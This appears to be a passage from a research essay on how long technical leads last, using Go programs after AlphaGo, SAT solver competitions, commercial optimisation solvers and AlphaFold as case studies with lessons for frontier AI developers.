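Fine Art was still well short of AlphaGo Master. A program that wins 90% of its games has about a 1 in 550 chance of winning 60 in a row.

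### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The AlphaGo Zero paper prompted a second wave of Go programs modeled on DeepMind's work, this time with public code. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had written an older Go program called Leela, worked out how much computing power a replication would need and asked volunteers to provide it. He described the new program, Leela Zero, on its project page as a fairly faithful copy of the published system that lacked only the trained network. Volunteers' computers played the training games. By April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

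Facebook started its own copy, ELF OpenGo, in early 2018 and had more hardware. On 2 May, it released the code and the trained network. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported 198 wins and 2 losses against Leela Zero. Facebook had first announced 200 to 0, but replayed the games after finding that Leela Zero had been getting less time per move. A longer series ended 980 to 18, which implies a lead of about 700 Elo points.

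ELF OpenGo also played four of the world's top 30 professionals, including the players ranked third and fifth. Each played five games, and the program won all 20. It ran on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had no time limit. A program that wins 86% of its games would win 20 in a row about one time in twenty, so ELF OpenGo was probably at least 300 Elo points stronger than these players, though the record doesn't show how much stronger.

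Facebook's team had changed the code while training the prototype that played the professionals, so nobody could reproduce that version exactly. The team trained a new version from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It reached a superhuman level after nine days and won 60% of its games against the prototype by the end of the run. When Facebook (2019) released this version, it acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the training, even with the code.

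Leela Zero's volunteers trained it partly on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks, and its later networks became much stronger than ELF OpenGo.

### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street to reduce the computing needed for training. KataGo became stronger than the final ELF OpenGo network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That was 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the roughly 74 GPU-years that ELF OpenGo's run had taken. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo won 60 to 64% of games, a lead of about 70 to 95 Elo points.

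Two changes help explain KataGo's savings in computing power. A network needs many finished games to learn to judge who is winning, but it needs deep searches to learn good moves. AlphaGo Zero searched equally deeply on every move. KataGo searches deeply on about a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same hardware. Wu also trained the network to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game. The final ownership of each point shows which parts of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone does not.

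To measure each change's effect, Wu trained KataGo for about two days without it and compared the strength. KataGo needed 1.37 times as much computing to reach the same level without the quick searches, and 1.65 times as much without the ownership and score predictions. Multiplying the factors for all six changes he tested gives about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the gains, because several changes helped more as training went on, and he attributes part of the rest to differences in engineering.

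ELF OpenGo might also have reached similar strength with half as many training steps, according to Tian and colleagues. That would reduce the saving to perhaps 25 or 30 times, which is still very large.

The table shows the computing power used in the main training runs. The last column gives the time from the AlphaGo Zero paper to each run's publication or completion. AlphaZero's figure is only roughly comparable with the others because a TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of work.

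| Training run | Hardware | Total computing | Level reached | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go version | 5,000 TPUs | 41 TPU-years | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 | 2 |
| ELF OpenGo, retrained | 2,000 GPUs | 74 GPU-years | Superhuman | 16 |
| KataGo, Feb 2019 | up to 35 GPUs | under 1 GPU-year | Barely superhuman | 16 |
| KataGo, June 2019 | about 27 GPUs | 1.4 GPU-years | Slightly above ELF OpenGo | 20 |
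| KataGo, June 2020 | up to 46 GPUs | about 18 GPU-years | About 1,000 Elo above the June 2019 run | 32 |

The AlphaZero result comes from DeepMind's preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and the dates and hardware of the KataGo runs come from the KataGo project's own records.

In 2018, copying AlphaGo Zero took the resources of a company the size of Facebook. A year later, one developer with an employer's support could train a stronger program than Facebook's on fewer than 30 GPUs. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability has also fallen for language models. A compute lead therefore loses some of its value once others find more efficient methods, even if they never use as much compute as the leader.

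Training the strongest programs still took a lot of computing, however. Developers used the savings in computing to train stronger programs, and by 2022 KataGo's networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days (about 41 GPU-years) of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is nearly thirty times as much as the June 2019 run. Volunteers have supplied the computing since November 2020. By spring 2026, the KataGo training site had received 93 million games from 1,385 contributors.

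### When the followers caught up

None of these programs played AlphaGo, so nobody knows exactly when they matched it. In chess, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero can be compared through Stockfish, which both played. In Go, the only outside programs on DeepMind's rating list were much weaker than AlphaGo. Crazy Stone, one of the best of them, was more than 3,000 points below AlphaGo Zero, and at that gap it should win less than one game in ten million. Human professionals are no more useful for comparison, since they lose every game to any of the top programs.

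The forum thread *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms* discusses a test that uses the games DeepMind published to measure how often newer programs choose the same moves as AlphaGo Zero. Other users pointed out that the test treats AlphaGo Zero's moves as the best ones. In one position, Leela Zero never considered AlphaGo Zero's move but, once shown it, rated it 0.3% better than its own choice. Some older programs matched AlphaGo Zero more often than newer ones did, which could mean that the newer ones had become stronger than AlphaGo Zero, but the test can't show whether they had.

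ELF OpenGo provides the earliest plausible date for another program matching AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues considered their network "arguably comparable" to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which had a network of the same depth. Measured to the May 2018 prototype, that version's lead lasted about six and a half months.

The 40-day version was stronger, and KataGo gives a rough latest date for matching it:

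- The three-day version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, so it was probably at least 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee.
- The 40-day version was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, which puts it at most about 850 above the three-day version.
- KataGo's June 2020 networks were over 1,000 points above ELF OpenGo.

If ELF OpenGo matched the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, KataGo had passed the 40-day version by June 2020, 32 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. This is a loose estimate because it adds up ratings from separate pools of programs, and KataGo's developers warn that large rating gaps may not hold against other opponents. Leela Zero's later networks may have passed the 40-day version sooner.

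October 2017 may also be too late a starting point. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Master already used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, with some human games and hand-made features added. DeepMind had therefore shown most of AlphaGo Zero's strength in January 2017, nine months before publishing the method. ELF OpenGo's unbeaten run against professionals came 16 months after Master's.

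DeepMind's publications probably helped other teams a great deal. In early 2017, when Tencent had only the first AlphaGo paper and Master's results to learn from, Fine Art was still losing about one game in ten to champions. Facebook's team had the AlphaGo Zero paper, and its program had an unbeaten record about four months after work began. But the team also had 2,000 GPUs, and we can't separate the effect of the paper from that of the computing power without knowing Fine Art's hardware.

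## SAT solver competitions, where winners publish their code

The Go programmers who followed AlphaGo had a published method, but no code and often too little computing power. Entrants in the SAT Competition can read the previous winner's code each year, and the organisers run all the entries in a track on the same machines. The contest has been held every year since 2002, sometimes as the SAT Race or SAT Challenge, so its results are a long record of leads at the highest level of disclosure.

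### What a SAT solver does

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one part of every clause has to be true. Take three clauses:

1. x or y
2. (not x) or y
3. (not y) or z

Suppose a solver starts by setting y to false. Clause 1 then requires x to be true and clause 2 requires x to be false, which is a conflict. The solver adds a new clause, "y", so it never sets y to false again. With y true, clause 3 forces z to be true, and the formula is satisfiable with either value of x. A fourth clause, "(not y) or (not z)", would make it unsatisfiable.

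Conflict-driven clause learning has dominated the field since about 2001. A formula with three variables has eight combinations of values, few enough to check by hand, but one with fifty has about $10^{15}$. Engineers use solvers on much larger formulas to verify chip designs and software. The contest measures speed on practical problems, so its entries do not include theoretical results such as the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the worst case.

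### Scoring and source code

In the main track, a solver has 5,000 seconds for each of several hundred problems, and one wrong answer disqualifies it. If it reports that a formula is satisfiable, it must print values that satisfy the formula. If it reports that no such values exist, it must produce a proof, which a separate program checks.

The organisers rank entries by average running time, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), the winner solved 327 of 400 problems and scored 2,265 seconds. The 73 unsolved problems account for 1,825 of those seconds, so the ranking depends mostly on how many problems a solver finishes.

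Entrants did not always have to publish their code. SAT-Race (2006) accepted compiled programs, which people can run but not easily read. By 2014 at the latest, entrants had to make their source code available under a research licence (SAT Competition, 2014). The organisers may not have applied this rule to every later event, since the only surviving copy of the 2015 winner, abcdSAT, seems to be a compiled program that its author kept. In 2022 the SAT Competition still exempted solvers that entered only a "No-Limits" track.

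The SAT Competition's current *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* allow entrants to build on other people's code without asking, if its licence permits, but not to submit a pure portfolio, which bundles several groups' solvers. The organisers encourage small modifications. In 2009 they introduced a track for altered versions of one open solver, MiniSat, and a later track does the same for another, CaDiCaL. Companies that sell optimisation solvers, by contrast, keep their code closed.

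### Who won

Armin Biere, a computer scientist now at the University of Freiburg, has written or co-written six of the 25 winners listed in the table. Up to 2020, the table mostly follows the choices in JKU Linz's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*, which leaves out portfolio solvers and uses the industrial track when the organisers split the contest.

| Years | Winners | Main code base |
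|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Limmat | Biere's own |
| 2003–2004 | Forklift, twice | its authors' own |
| 2005–2008 | SatELite-GTI, MiniSat, RSat, MiniSat | MiniSat in three of the four |
| 2009 | PrecoSAT | Biere's own |
| 2010 | CryptoMiniSat | MiniSat |
| 2011–2012 | Glucose, twice | MiniSat |
| 2013–2014 | Lingeling, twice | Biere's own |
| 2015 | abcdSAT | Glucose and Lingeling |
| 2016–2019 | four versions of MapleSAT | Glucose |
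| 2020 | Kissat | CaDiCaL, by Biere's group |
| 2021–2022 | two modified versions of Kissat | Kissat |
| 2023 | SBVA-CaDiCaL | CaDiCaL |
| 2024 | a new Kissat | Biere's group's own |
| 2025 | AE-Kissat-MAB | Kissat |
| 2026 | satsuma-iter+kissat | Kissat |

The winning team kept first place the following year in only four of 24 cases. No team has won twice in a row since Lingeling's did in 2014. Twelve winners were other people's modifications of earlier winners, and nine of those date from 2015 or later.

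The margins are usually small. Limmat won in 2002 by one problem in a tie-break. *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) lists 284 problems solved by the winner and 272 by the runner-up. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) gives 306 and 290. In 2025 the scores were 327 and 321, with the winner ten problems ahead of the runner-up on satisfiable formulas and four behind on unsatisfiable ones.

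Gaps of this size can depend on the computer used. In 2019 CaDiCaL solved more problems than the winner but had a worse score. When JKU Linz ran both solvers on its own slower machines, CaDiCaL solved fewer problems than the winner.

### Reruns of past winners

Each contest uses mostly new problems, so results from different years are not comparable. To compare solvers across years, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (*The SAT Museum*, 2023) ran 24 old solvers, most of them past winners, on identical machines. They used 2,000 problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. They could not find a copy of Forklift, so they used its predecessor, BerkMin.

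Newer solvers solved more problems on every set, with small exceptions. This held even on the 2011 problems, which matters because a critic had suggested that recent contests select problems that suit recent solvers. The authors admit that they are not neutral, since all of them have entered or organised the competition.

Progress was usually slow, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began simplifying the formula before searching. Grace also found uneven progress, with the best solving times falling 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. She thought this difference was probably too large for the newer computers of 2011 to explain.

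Biere and colleagues also compared how long each solver took on each problem. The solvers fell into groups that closely matched their release dates, with one break when simplification arrived and another in 2016, when new search heuristics came in. This is good evidence that techniques spread between teams within a few years.

The gains don't carry over to every use. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison of solvers on a related task, satisfying as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all. The winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat on this task, except on two families of problems.

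### New solvers on an old computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried to separate software progress from hardware progress. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group finished.

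| | Best old solver | Best new solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 (Grasp) | 106 (Glucose) |
| 2019 computer | 93 (siege) | 195 (MapleSAT) |

New software alone raised the number of problems solved by 33 and new hardware alone raised it by 20, but together they raised it by 122, so it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the progress. The newest solvers seem to rely on modern machines. MapleSAT did best on the 2019 computer but solved only 77 problems on the old one, well behind Glucose.

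Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". They object to the small, unusual problem set and to wrong answers that the study counted as solved. On one problem, zChaff, a solver from 2001, wrongly reported within a tenth of a second that the formula was satisfiable, and Grasp made the same error. Counting wrong answers as solved helped the old solvers most, so a correction would strengthen the study's conclusion that software mattered at least as much as hardware, though the exact numbers are less reliable.

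The 2026 contest also gives a rough idea of what extra computing buys. In *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a research group in Karlsruhe reports the winning results:

- The best solver in the main track finished 276 problems in up to 5,000 seconds each.
- The best solver on 32 cores finished 300 in up to 1,000 seconds.
- The same program on 800 cores finished 301 in up to 200 seconds.

Going from 32 to 800 cores mainly saved time. A compute lead helps little in this contest, unlike in training large AI models.

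### Does open code make leads short?

Kissat won the SAT Competition in 2020, and versions of it modified by other people won in 2021 and 2022, so a rival needed at most a year to pass it. Because the contest is annual, its results can't show whether a rival caught up sooner. This turnover alone also doesn't establish that publishing code makes leads short.

But turnover was already high before the source-code rule. First place changed hands 8 times in the 11 years after the first contest, up to 2013, and 12 times in the 13 years after that. The difference is too small to show much, and the early period isn't a clean comparison because anyone could already read MiniSat's code. Rivals could also win without seeing a solver's code, as Limmat did in 2002 using the ideas of zChaff, which had been described in a 2001 paper but not yet released.

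First place is also a poor measure of who is ahead. A rival that adds one good idea to the best public solver can win by solving a few more problems, even though nearly all of its strength comes from someone else's work. Every winner since 2020 has used code from Biere's group, but the group itself entered only two of the seven. The 2021 winner improved how the group's solver, Kissat, chooses which variable to try next, and the 2022 winner made more aggressive use of random search. The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects interchangeable parts of a formula so that the solver doesn't search equivalent cases twice. Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) had already shown in *Satsuma* that the tool speeds up Kissat.

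In July 2026 the competition gave Biere an award for these contributions, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026). A co-author of the rival solver Glucose had already described the 2022 contest as a celebration of Biere's work on Kissat, though another team had entered the winning version. That description appears in *SAT Competition 2022* (2022), on the site of LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux.

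Rivals could copy the code from Biere's group in minutes but seem to have found it harder to acquire the skill behind it. Biere and two colleagues, who had far more experience with CaDiCaL than anyone else, won the 2023 contest's track for altered versions of the program. In 2024 the group entered a new version of Kissat in the main track and won all three categories. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024), the runners-up were far behind even though they had built on earlier versions of Kissat.

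Modern solvers pause their search to simplify the formula, and Biere and colleagues note that it is hard to decide when and for how long. Kissat has fewer simplification techniques than CaDiCaL but runs them more aggressively. A rival can read those settings in the code, but the code mostly leaves out the experiments that led to them, including the failed ones.

Other people have this kind of skill too. Mao Luo and Chu-Min Li helped develop the technique behind the 2017 winner and were on the team that won in 2025, when Biere's group came second. So a developer that publishes its code can expect to lose first place within a year, but it can win it back if it keeps its experts and they keep working. A cautious leader that paused capability work to focus on safety would lose this benefit.

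### Solvers written by AI

AI may weaken the advantage of experienced people. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system that rewrites whole solvers. The researchers gave it five solvers from the 2024 contest. One Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. The system tested each new version on the 2024 problems, using 800 computers, and used the results to plan the next changes.

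SATLUTION repeated this for 70 rounds. Its checks caught 4 versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, 11 that crashed on some problems and 9 that were much slower. After about 50 rounds, its solver outperformed the human-written 2025 winner on the 2024 problems.

The more important test used the 2025 problems, which had not been used in developing the solvers. The best three AI-written solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. On the same machines, the 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331, both slightly more than in the contest because the machines were faster. The best AI-written solver's lead over the winner was about four times the winner's lead over the runner-up. The result may overstate SATLUTION's performance if the researchers picked the three solvers by their scores on the 2025 problems, but even the weakest of the three solved ten more problems than the human winner.

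Yu and colleagues published the SATLUTION results in September 2025, a month after the contest, so the human winner's lead over the AI lasted about a month at most. SATLUTION started from the 2024 code, which the human entrants could also use, and didn't learn from that winner. It still needed human help, because versions without the researchers' initial written rules consistently did worse. But it replaced much of the slow trial and error that had given experienced teams their advantage. If that holds up, open code may shorten leads more in future than it has so far.

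The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets out separate awards in each 2026 track for solvers that AI wrote or tuned, and bars them from the regular prizes. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), whose solver won the regular parallel track, declare in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* that AI neither tuned it nor wrote its code autonomously. SAtRes, their research group, lists the winners of the regular tracks but gives no scores for the AI categories, so the 2025 rerun is still the better guide to how AI-written solvers compare with human-written ones.

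## Commercial optimisation solvers, where a lead lasted

Winners of the SAT Competition publish their code and usually lose first place within a year. Companies that sell solvers for mixed integer programming keep their code secret, and their lead over open solvers has lasted far longer. From 2011 to 2023, the established open solvers took at least ten times as long as the best commercial solver on the same problems. The commercial solvers were much closer to each other, with the leader usually only a year or two of progress ahead.

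### A packing problem

Suppose a van can carry 10 kg. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and earns €30, parcel B weighs 5 kg and earns €24, and parcel C weighs 5 kg and earns €22. Nothing else fits beside A, so the best load is B and C, which earns €46.

A solver first allows parcels to be cut into pieces, which turns the task into a linear program that is much easier to solve. The best answer is then all of A plus four fifths of B, worth €49.20, and no load of whole parcels can beat that figure. The solver next splits the problem into two cases, and the limit falls to €49 if B is loaded and €47.60 if it isn't. It keeps splitting until no remaining case can beat €46, which proves that B and C are the best choice.

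The solver can avoid all this by adding two rules at the start: A and B never fit together, and neither do A and C. The version with cuttable parcels then gives B and C immediately. Developers call such rules cutting planes, and commercial solvers use many kinds of them.

Companies use solvers to plan production, deliveries and staff rosters, and real problems can have more than a million constraints. *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), from the modelling software company GAMS, notes that faster solvers can save businesses millions of dollars. By 2023 Gurobi, one of the main vendors, had over 2,500 customers, including Air France.

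### Ten times slower for twelve years

Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published comparisons of optimisation software since about 1998. He runs the solvers on the same problems and averages their running times $t_i$, in seconds, with a shifted geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}(t_i+10)\right)^{1/N}-10$$

The geometric mean keeps a few very long runs from dominating the result, and the ten-second shift does the same for very easy problems.

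The table shows average times relative to the fastest solver, which scores 1. Gurobi, CPLEX (IBM), Xpress (FICO) and COPT (Cardinal Operations, a Chinese company) are commercial. HiGHS, SCIP and CBC are open. The figures up to 2018 come from Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), and the 2026 row comes from his update of it. Alibaba's solver team copied his December 2023 results into *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023).

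| Date | Gurobi | CPLEX | Xpress | COPT | HiGHS | SCIP | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2011 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.21 | – | – | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Aug 2012 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | – | – | 15.6 | 13.4 |
| Sep 2017 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.46 | – | – | 16 | 24 |
| Nov 2018 | 1 | 1.48 | 2.01 | – | – | – | – |
| Dec 2023 | 1 | – | – | 1.74 | 9.98 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| Early 2026 | – | – | – | 1 | 7.36 | 9.93 | – |

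The rows are only roughly comparable. Mittelmann changed computers and moved from 87 problems to 240 in 2018, and SCIP ran on several processor cores up to 2017 but apparently on one core later. MIPCL, a newcomer missing from the table, came closer to Gurobi in 2017, taking 7.5 times as long. Still, the gap between Gurobi and SCIP was about the same in 2023 as in 2011, so the open solvers were improving about as fast as the leader.

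Comparing open solvers with an old commercial one gives a minimum for how many years they lag. Alibaba's team ran CPLEX 12.9, released in March 2019, on Mittelmann's 240 problems, using a computer closely matched to his. With default settings, CPLEX solved 214 of them and averaged 163 seconds. The open solver HiGHS solved 162 in early 2026 and averaged 743 seconds. The best-known open solvers were therefore still well behind a commercial program almost seven years old.

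### Software and hardware from 2001 to 2020

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues measured how much faster the best commercial solvers had become. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and took the fastest result from each generation. They estimated the effect of hardware by running an old version of CPLEX on both a Pentium III and the modern computer.

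| | Software | Hardware | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9 times | 20 times | 180 times |
| Mixed integer programming | 50 times | 20 times | 1,000 times |

Because speed-ups multiply, shares of the gain are most fairly measured with logarithms. By that measure, software accounted for about 57% of the gain in mixed integer programming and 42% in linear programming. The 50-fold software speed-up in mixed integer programming equals 22% a year, far below the yearly doubling that Grace estimated for an earlier period. But it covers only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. The newest test set has 240 problems, including 149 that no 2001 solver could finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The 2020 solvers averaged 104 seconds on those 149.

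At 22% a year, a tenfold gap equals almost twelve years of progress. Gurobi's lead over CPLEX equals about ten months in September 2017 and about two years in November 2018. These conversions are rough because the rate comes from a different mix of problems, but they suggest that if Gurobi's development had stopped in 2017, it would have stayed ahead of SCIP for a decade but lost first place to CPLEX within a year.

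### Why open solvers did not catch up

The lead probably lasted mainly because a commercial solver's speed comes from hundreds of small techniques, so a rival can't catch up by rebuilding one of them. Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helps a shrinking share of problems, and that the ideas interact, since removing some variables often lets another step remove more. Around 2010 the three leading commercial solvers had nearly equal average times, but on a single problem the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Gurobi (2024) reported that version 12.0 was 2.2% faster than its predecessor with one method for linear programs and 4.4% faster with another.

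Choosing when to use each trick also matters. Alibaba's team searched for good settings for each of the 240 problems, and CPLEX's average time fell from 163 to 60 seconds, faster than Gurobi's 72. The team tuned and tested on the same problems, so the result overstates what a customer would get, but it shows how much speed depends on settings rather than on new algorithms.

Vendors also have more problems to tune on than open developers do. IBM's developers measured CPLEX's progress up to 2012 on 2,928 models, and FICO has a collection of practical models, the largest of which has over 200 million variables. The public library that most open developers rely on is smaller, with 1,065 problems in its 2017 edition, 240 of them marked for benchmarking (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2019).

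The gap seems to come from incentives more than from a shortage of people. More than twenty people wrote *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), partly with public research money, but a university researcher gets little credit for a 2% speed-up that a vendor could sell. GAMS notes that companies dominate linear and mixed integer solvers, while academics can still build careers on solvers for nonlinear problems.

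Experienced developers also tend to move to the companies. Tobias Achterberg wrote SCIP as a doctoral student in Berlin, then worked on CPLEX, and by 2018 was at Gurobi. Such moves can quickly erase one company's lead over another. Robert Bixby, Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg had all worked on CPLEX before they started Gurobi in 2008. They presented their first results late that year, after 18 months of work, including nine months of coding. By November 2011 Gurobi was level with CPLEX.

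Many commercial licences contain a "DeWitt clause", which forbids users from publishing comparisons without the vendor's permission. These clauses make it harder for rivals and customers to see where a solver is weak.

### COPT's rise

Cardinal Operations released COPT in 2019, and Ye (2026) writes in *Mathematical Programming in the Era of AI* that Alibaba and Huawei then set up solver teams. Ye belongs to the team behind COPT, so he isn't a neutral source, but Mittelmann's results support the claim that COPT rose quickly. COPT was the fastest solver for linear programs in Mittelmann's 2023 tests, about four years after its launch. Gurobi took 11% longer to find a solution accurate enough to pass and 36% longer to find an exact corner solution, which many applications need.

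COPT was slower to catch up in mixed integer programming. Gurobi was still 1.74 times as fast in December 2023, a lead equal to almost three years of progress at the rate Koch and colleagues measured.

Tuning on public problems could explain some of COPT's success. Mittelmann (2025) checked for this in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, using 16 linear programming problems that he keeps secret. With those problems included, COPT stayed first, and its lead over Huawei's OptVerse grew from 45% to 76%.

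OptVerse did worse on a similar check. In October 2025 it narrowly beat COPT on the 240 mixed integer problems, whose rows and columns Mittelmann had shuffled. He then shuffled them again, which doesn't change them mathematically, and OptVerse took 1.35 times as long as COPT, rising to 1.72 times by early 2026. Luck plays some part in any shuffle, but the drop suggests that Huawei had tuned OptVerse to the earlier arrangement.

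### The vendors leave the public tests

Nobody can say whether COPT has now passed Gurobi in mixed integer programming, because Gurobi no longer takes part in Mittelmann's tests. The dispute that led to this began at a conference in November 2018, when Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as FICO's Xpress, based on 99 problems it had chosen from a set of 240. On the full set, it was 1.48 and 2.01 times as fast. Gurobi apologised, but IBM and FICO demanded that Mittelmann remove their results, and he removed Gurobi's too.

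Gurobi later returned, then withdrew again in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. Alibaba's MindOpt followed in December. Gurobi said the test sets were too small and that Mittelmann lacked the resources to detect over-tuning, especially by machine learning. The OptVerse episode shows that the second complaint had some basis. Gurobi also had a commercial reason to leave, because it had lost first place in linear programming by the time it withdrew.

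The remaining evidence on Gurobi is limited. *MIP performance comparison between COPT and Highs* (2025), one user's test on scheduling problems, found that COPT performed about as well as Gurobi on medium-sized problems and worse on larger ones, but it gives no detailed figures.

### A published method spreads faster

Open solvers have caught up much faster where progress came from one published method. In November 2023 the COPT team and university colleagues published cuPDLP-C, which solves very large linear programs on GPUs. It relies on repeated matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. NVIDIA then built an open-source solver, cuOpt, whose early code Ye describes as influenced by cuPDLP-C. By January 2026 cuOpt was the fastest solver in Mittelmann's main linear programming test, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, with COPT's GPU version 15% slower. COPT was ahead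 again by March, in a run on newer chips. cuOpt had caught up in about 26 months, while HiGHS, running on an ordinary processor, still took 20 times as long as cuOpt.

cuOpt has also improved quickly at finding good solutions to mixed integer problems. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) describes a test that gives each solver ten minutes on 233 problems and scores how close its best solution is to the optimum, averaged over the whole run. To respect the DeWitt clauses, GAMS combines COPT, CPLEX and Xpress into one benchmark that takes the best of the three on each problem. In March cuOpt's score was 18 times worse than that benchmark on a small NVIDIA GPU and 13 times worse on a larger one. By October it was only twice as bad, and better than the average of the three commercial solvers. Part of this may be due to changes in the test computers, and GAMS (2026) later noted that cuOpt had used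 20 threads in October where the others used 10.

Commercial solvers still have a large lead in proving that a solution is optimal, where cutting planes and other accumulated techniques matter most. In the October test, cuOpt proved optimality on 86 problems and HiGHS on 128, while at least one of the three commercial solvers did so on 212.

### What frontier AI companies have in common with solver vendors

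A frontier AI company has several of the features that protected the solver vendors. It keeps its best models closed, has private data and tests, and employs people whose experience is hard to replace. Much of its progress probably also comes from many small improvements to data and training, which rivals would have to rediscover one at a time.

Other features of the solver market don't carry over to frontier AI. A solver's answer, such as a delivery plan, reveals almost nothing about how the solver found it, whereas competitors can distil a language model from its answers. Solver vendors sell to a few thousand customers each, and for years few rich companies thought the market worth entering. When Chinese companies entered, one took the lead in linear programming within about four years. Frontier AI already has many rich competitors. It also depends far more on computing power, which can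 protect a leader but gave solver vendors little protection.

The lead over open solvers is also the wrong one for a cautious AI developer to count on. The developer's closest rivals are other large companies with similar resources, often staffed by former colleagues, so they resemble CPLEX in 2017 more than SCIP. Even a solver vendor with secret code, private test problems and a stable team led such rivals by only a year or two.

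## AlphaFold and o1, where rivals saw the result but not the method

When DeepMind demonstrated its protein program AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, outsiders couldn't run it and study how it behaved, as they could with a commercial solver. For more than seven months they had only its scores and an outline of how it worked. Rivals could learn a little more from OpenAI's language model o1, announced in September 2024, because customers could use it, but OpenAI kept the training method secret. Both cases help show how much rivals gain just from learning that something is possible.

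### Protein structures and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the amino acid sequence fairly easily, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take years. Structure prediction programs try to compute the shape from the sequence.

The field's main contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or are about to find, and send only the sequences to the teams, which usually have three weeks to respond. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Since nobody has published these results, teams can't tune their programs to them.

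The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a program puts in the right place. As a rough guide, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that random guesses score about 20, a broadly correct shape scores about 50, and scores above 90 require nearly all the details to be right. Laboratory measurements contain errors too, so the assessors treat scores above 90 as competitive with experiment.

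DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with the original AlphaFold, and won. AlQuraishi says its two talks at the conference were detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that other groups had passed the 2018 program by the 2020 contest. That lead therefore lasted less than two years, but we can't date its end more precisely because the contest is held only every second year.

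AlphaFold 2 was far better. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that it had reached laboratory-level accuracy on about two thirds of the proteins (*Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research*). Its median score was 92.4 (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*). Other groups scored higher on only four of the 96 targets.

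### RoseTTAFold

DeepMind's conference talk described AlphaFold 2 only in outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features that they learned from it:

- The network read the sequences of related proteins directly, where older programs used summary statistics.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of the chain.
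- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids.
- It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from the sequences to the final shape.

The talk left out the exact architecture and training procedure. AlQuraishi complained that it "barely resembled a methods talk." Until July 2021, the best public explanation was a single diagram from DeepMind's press release, according to Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021).

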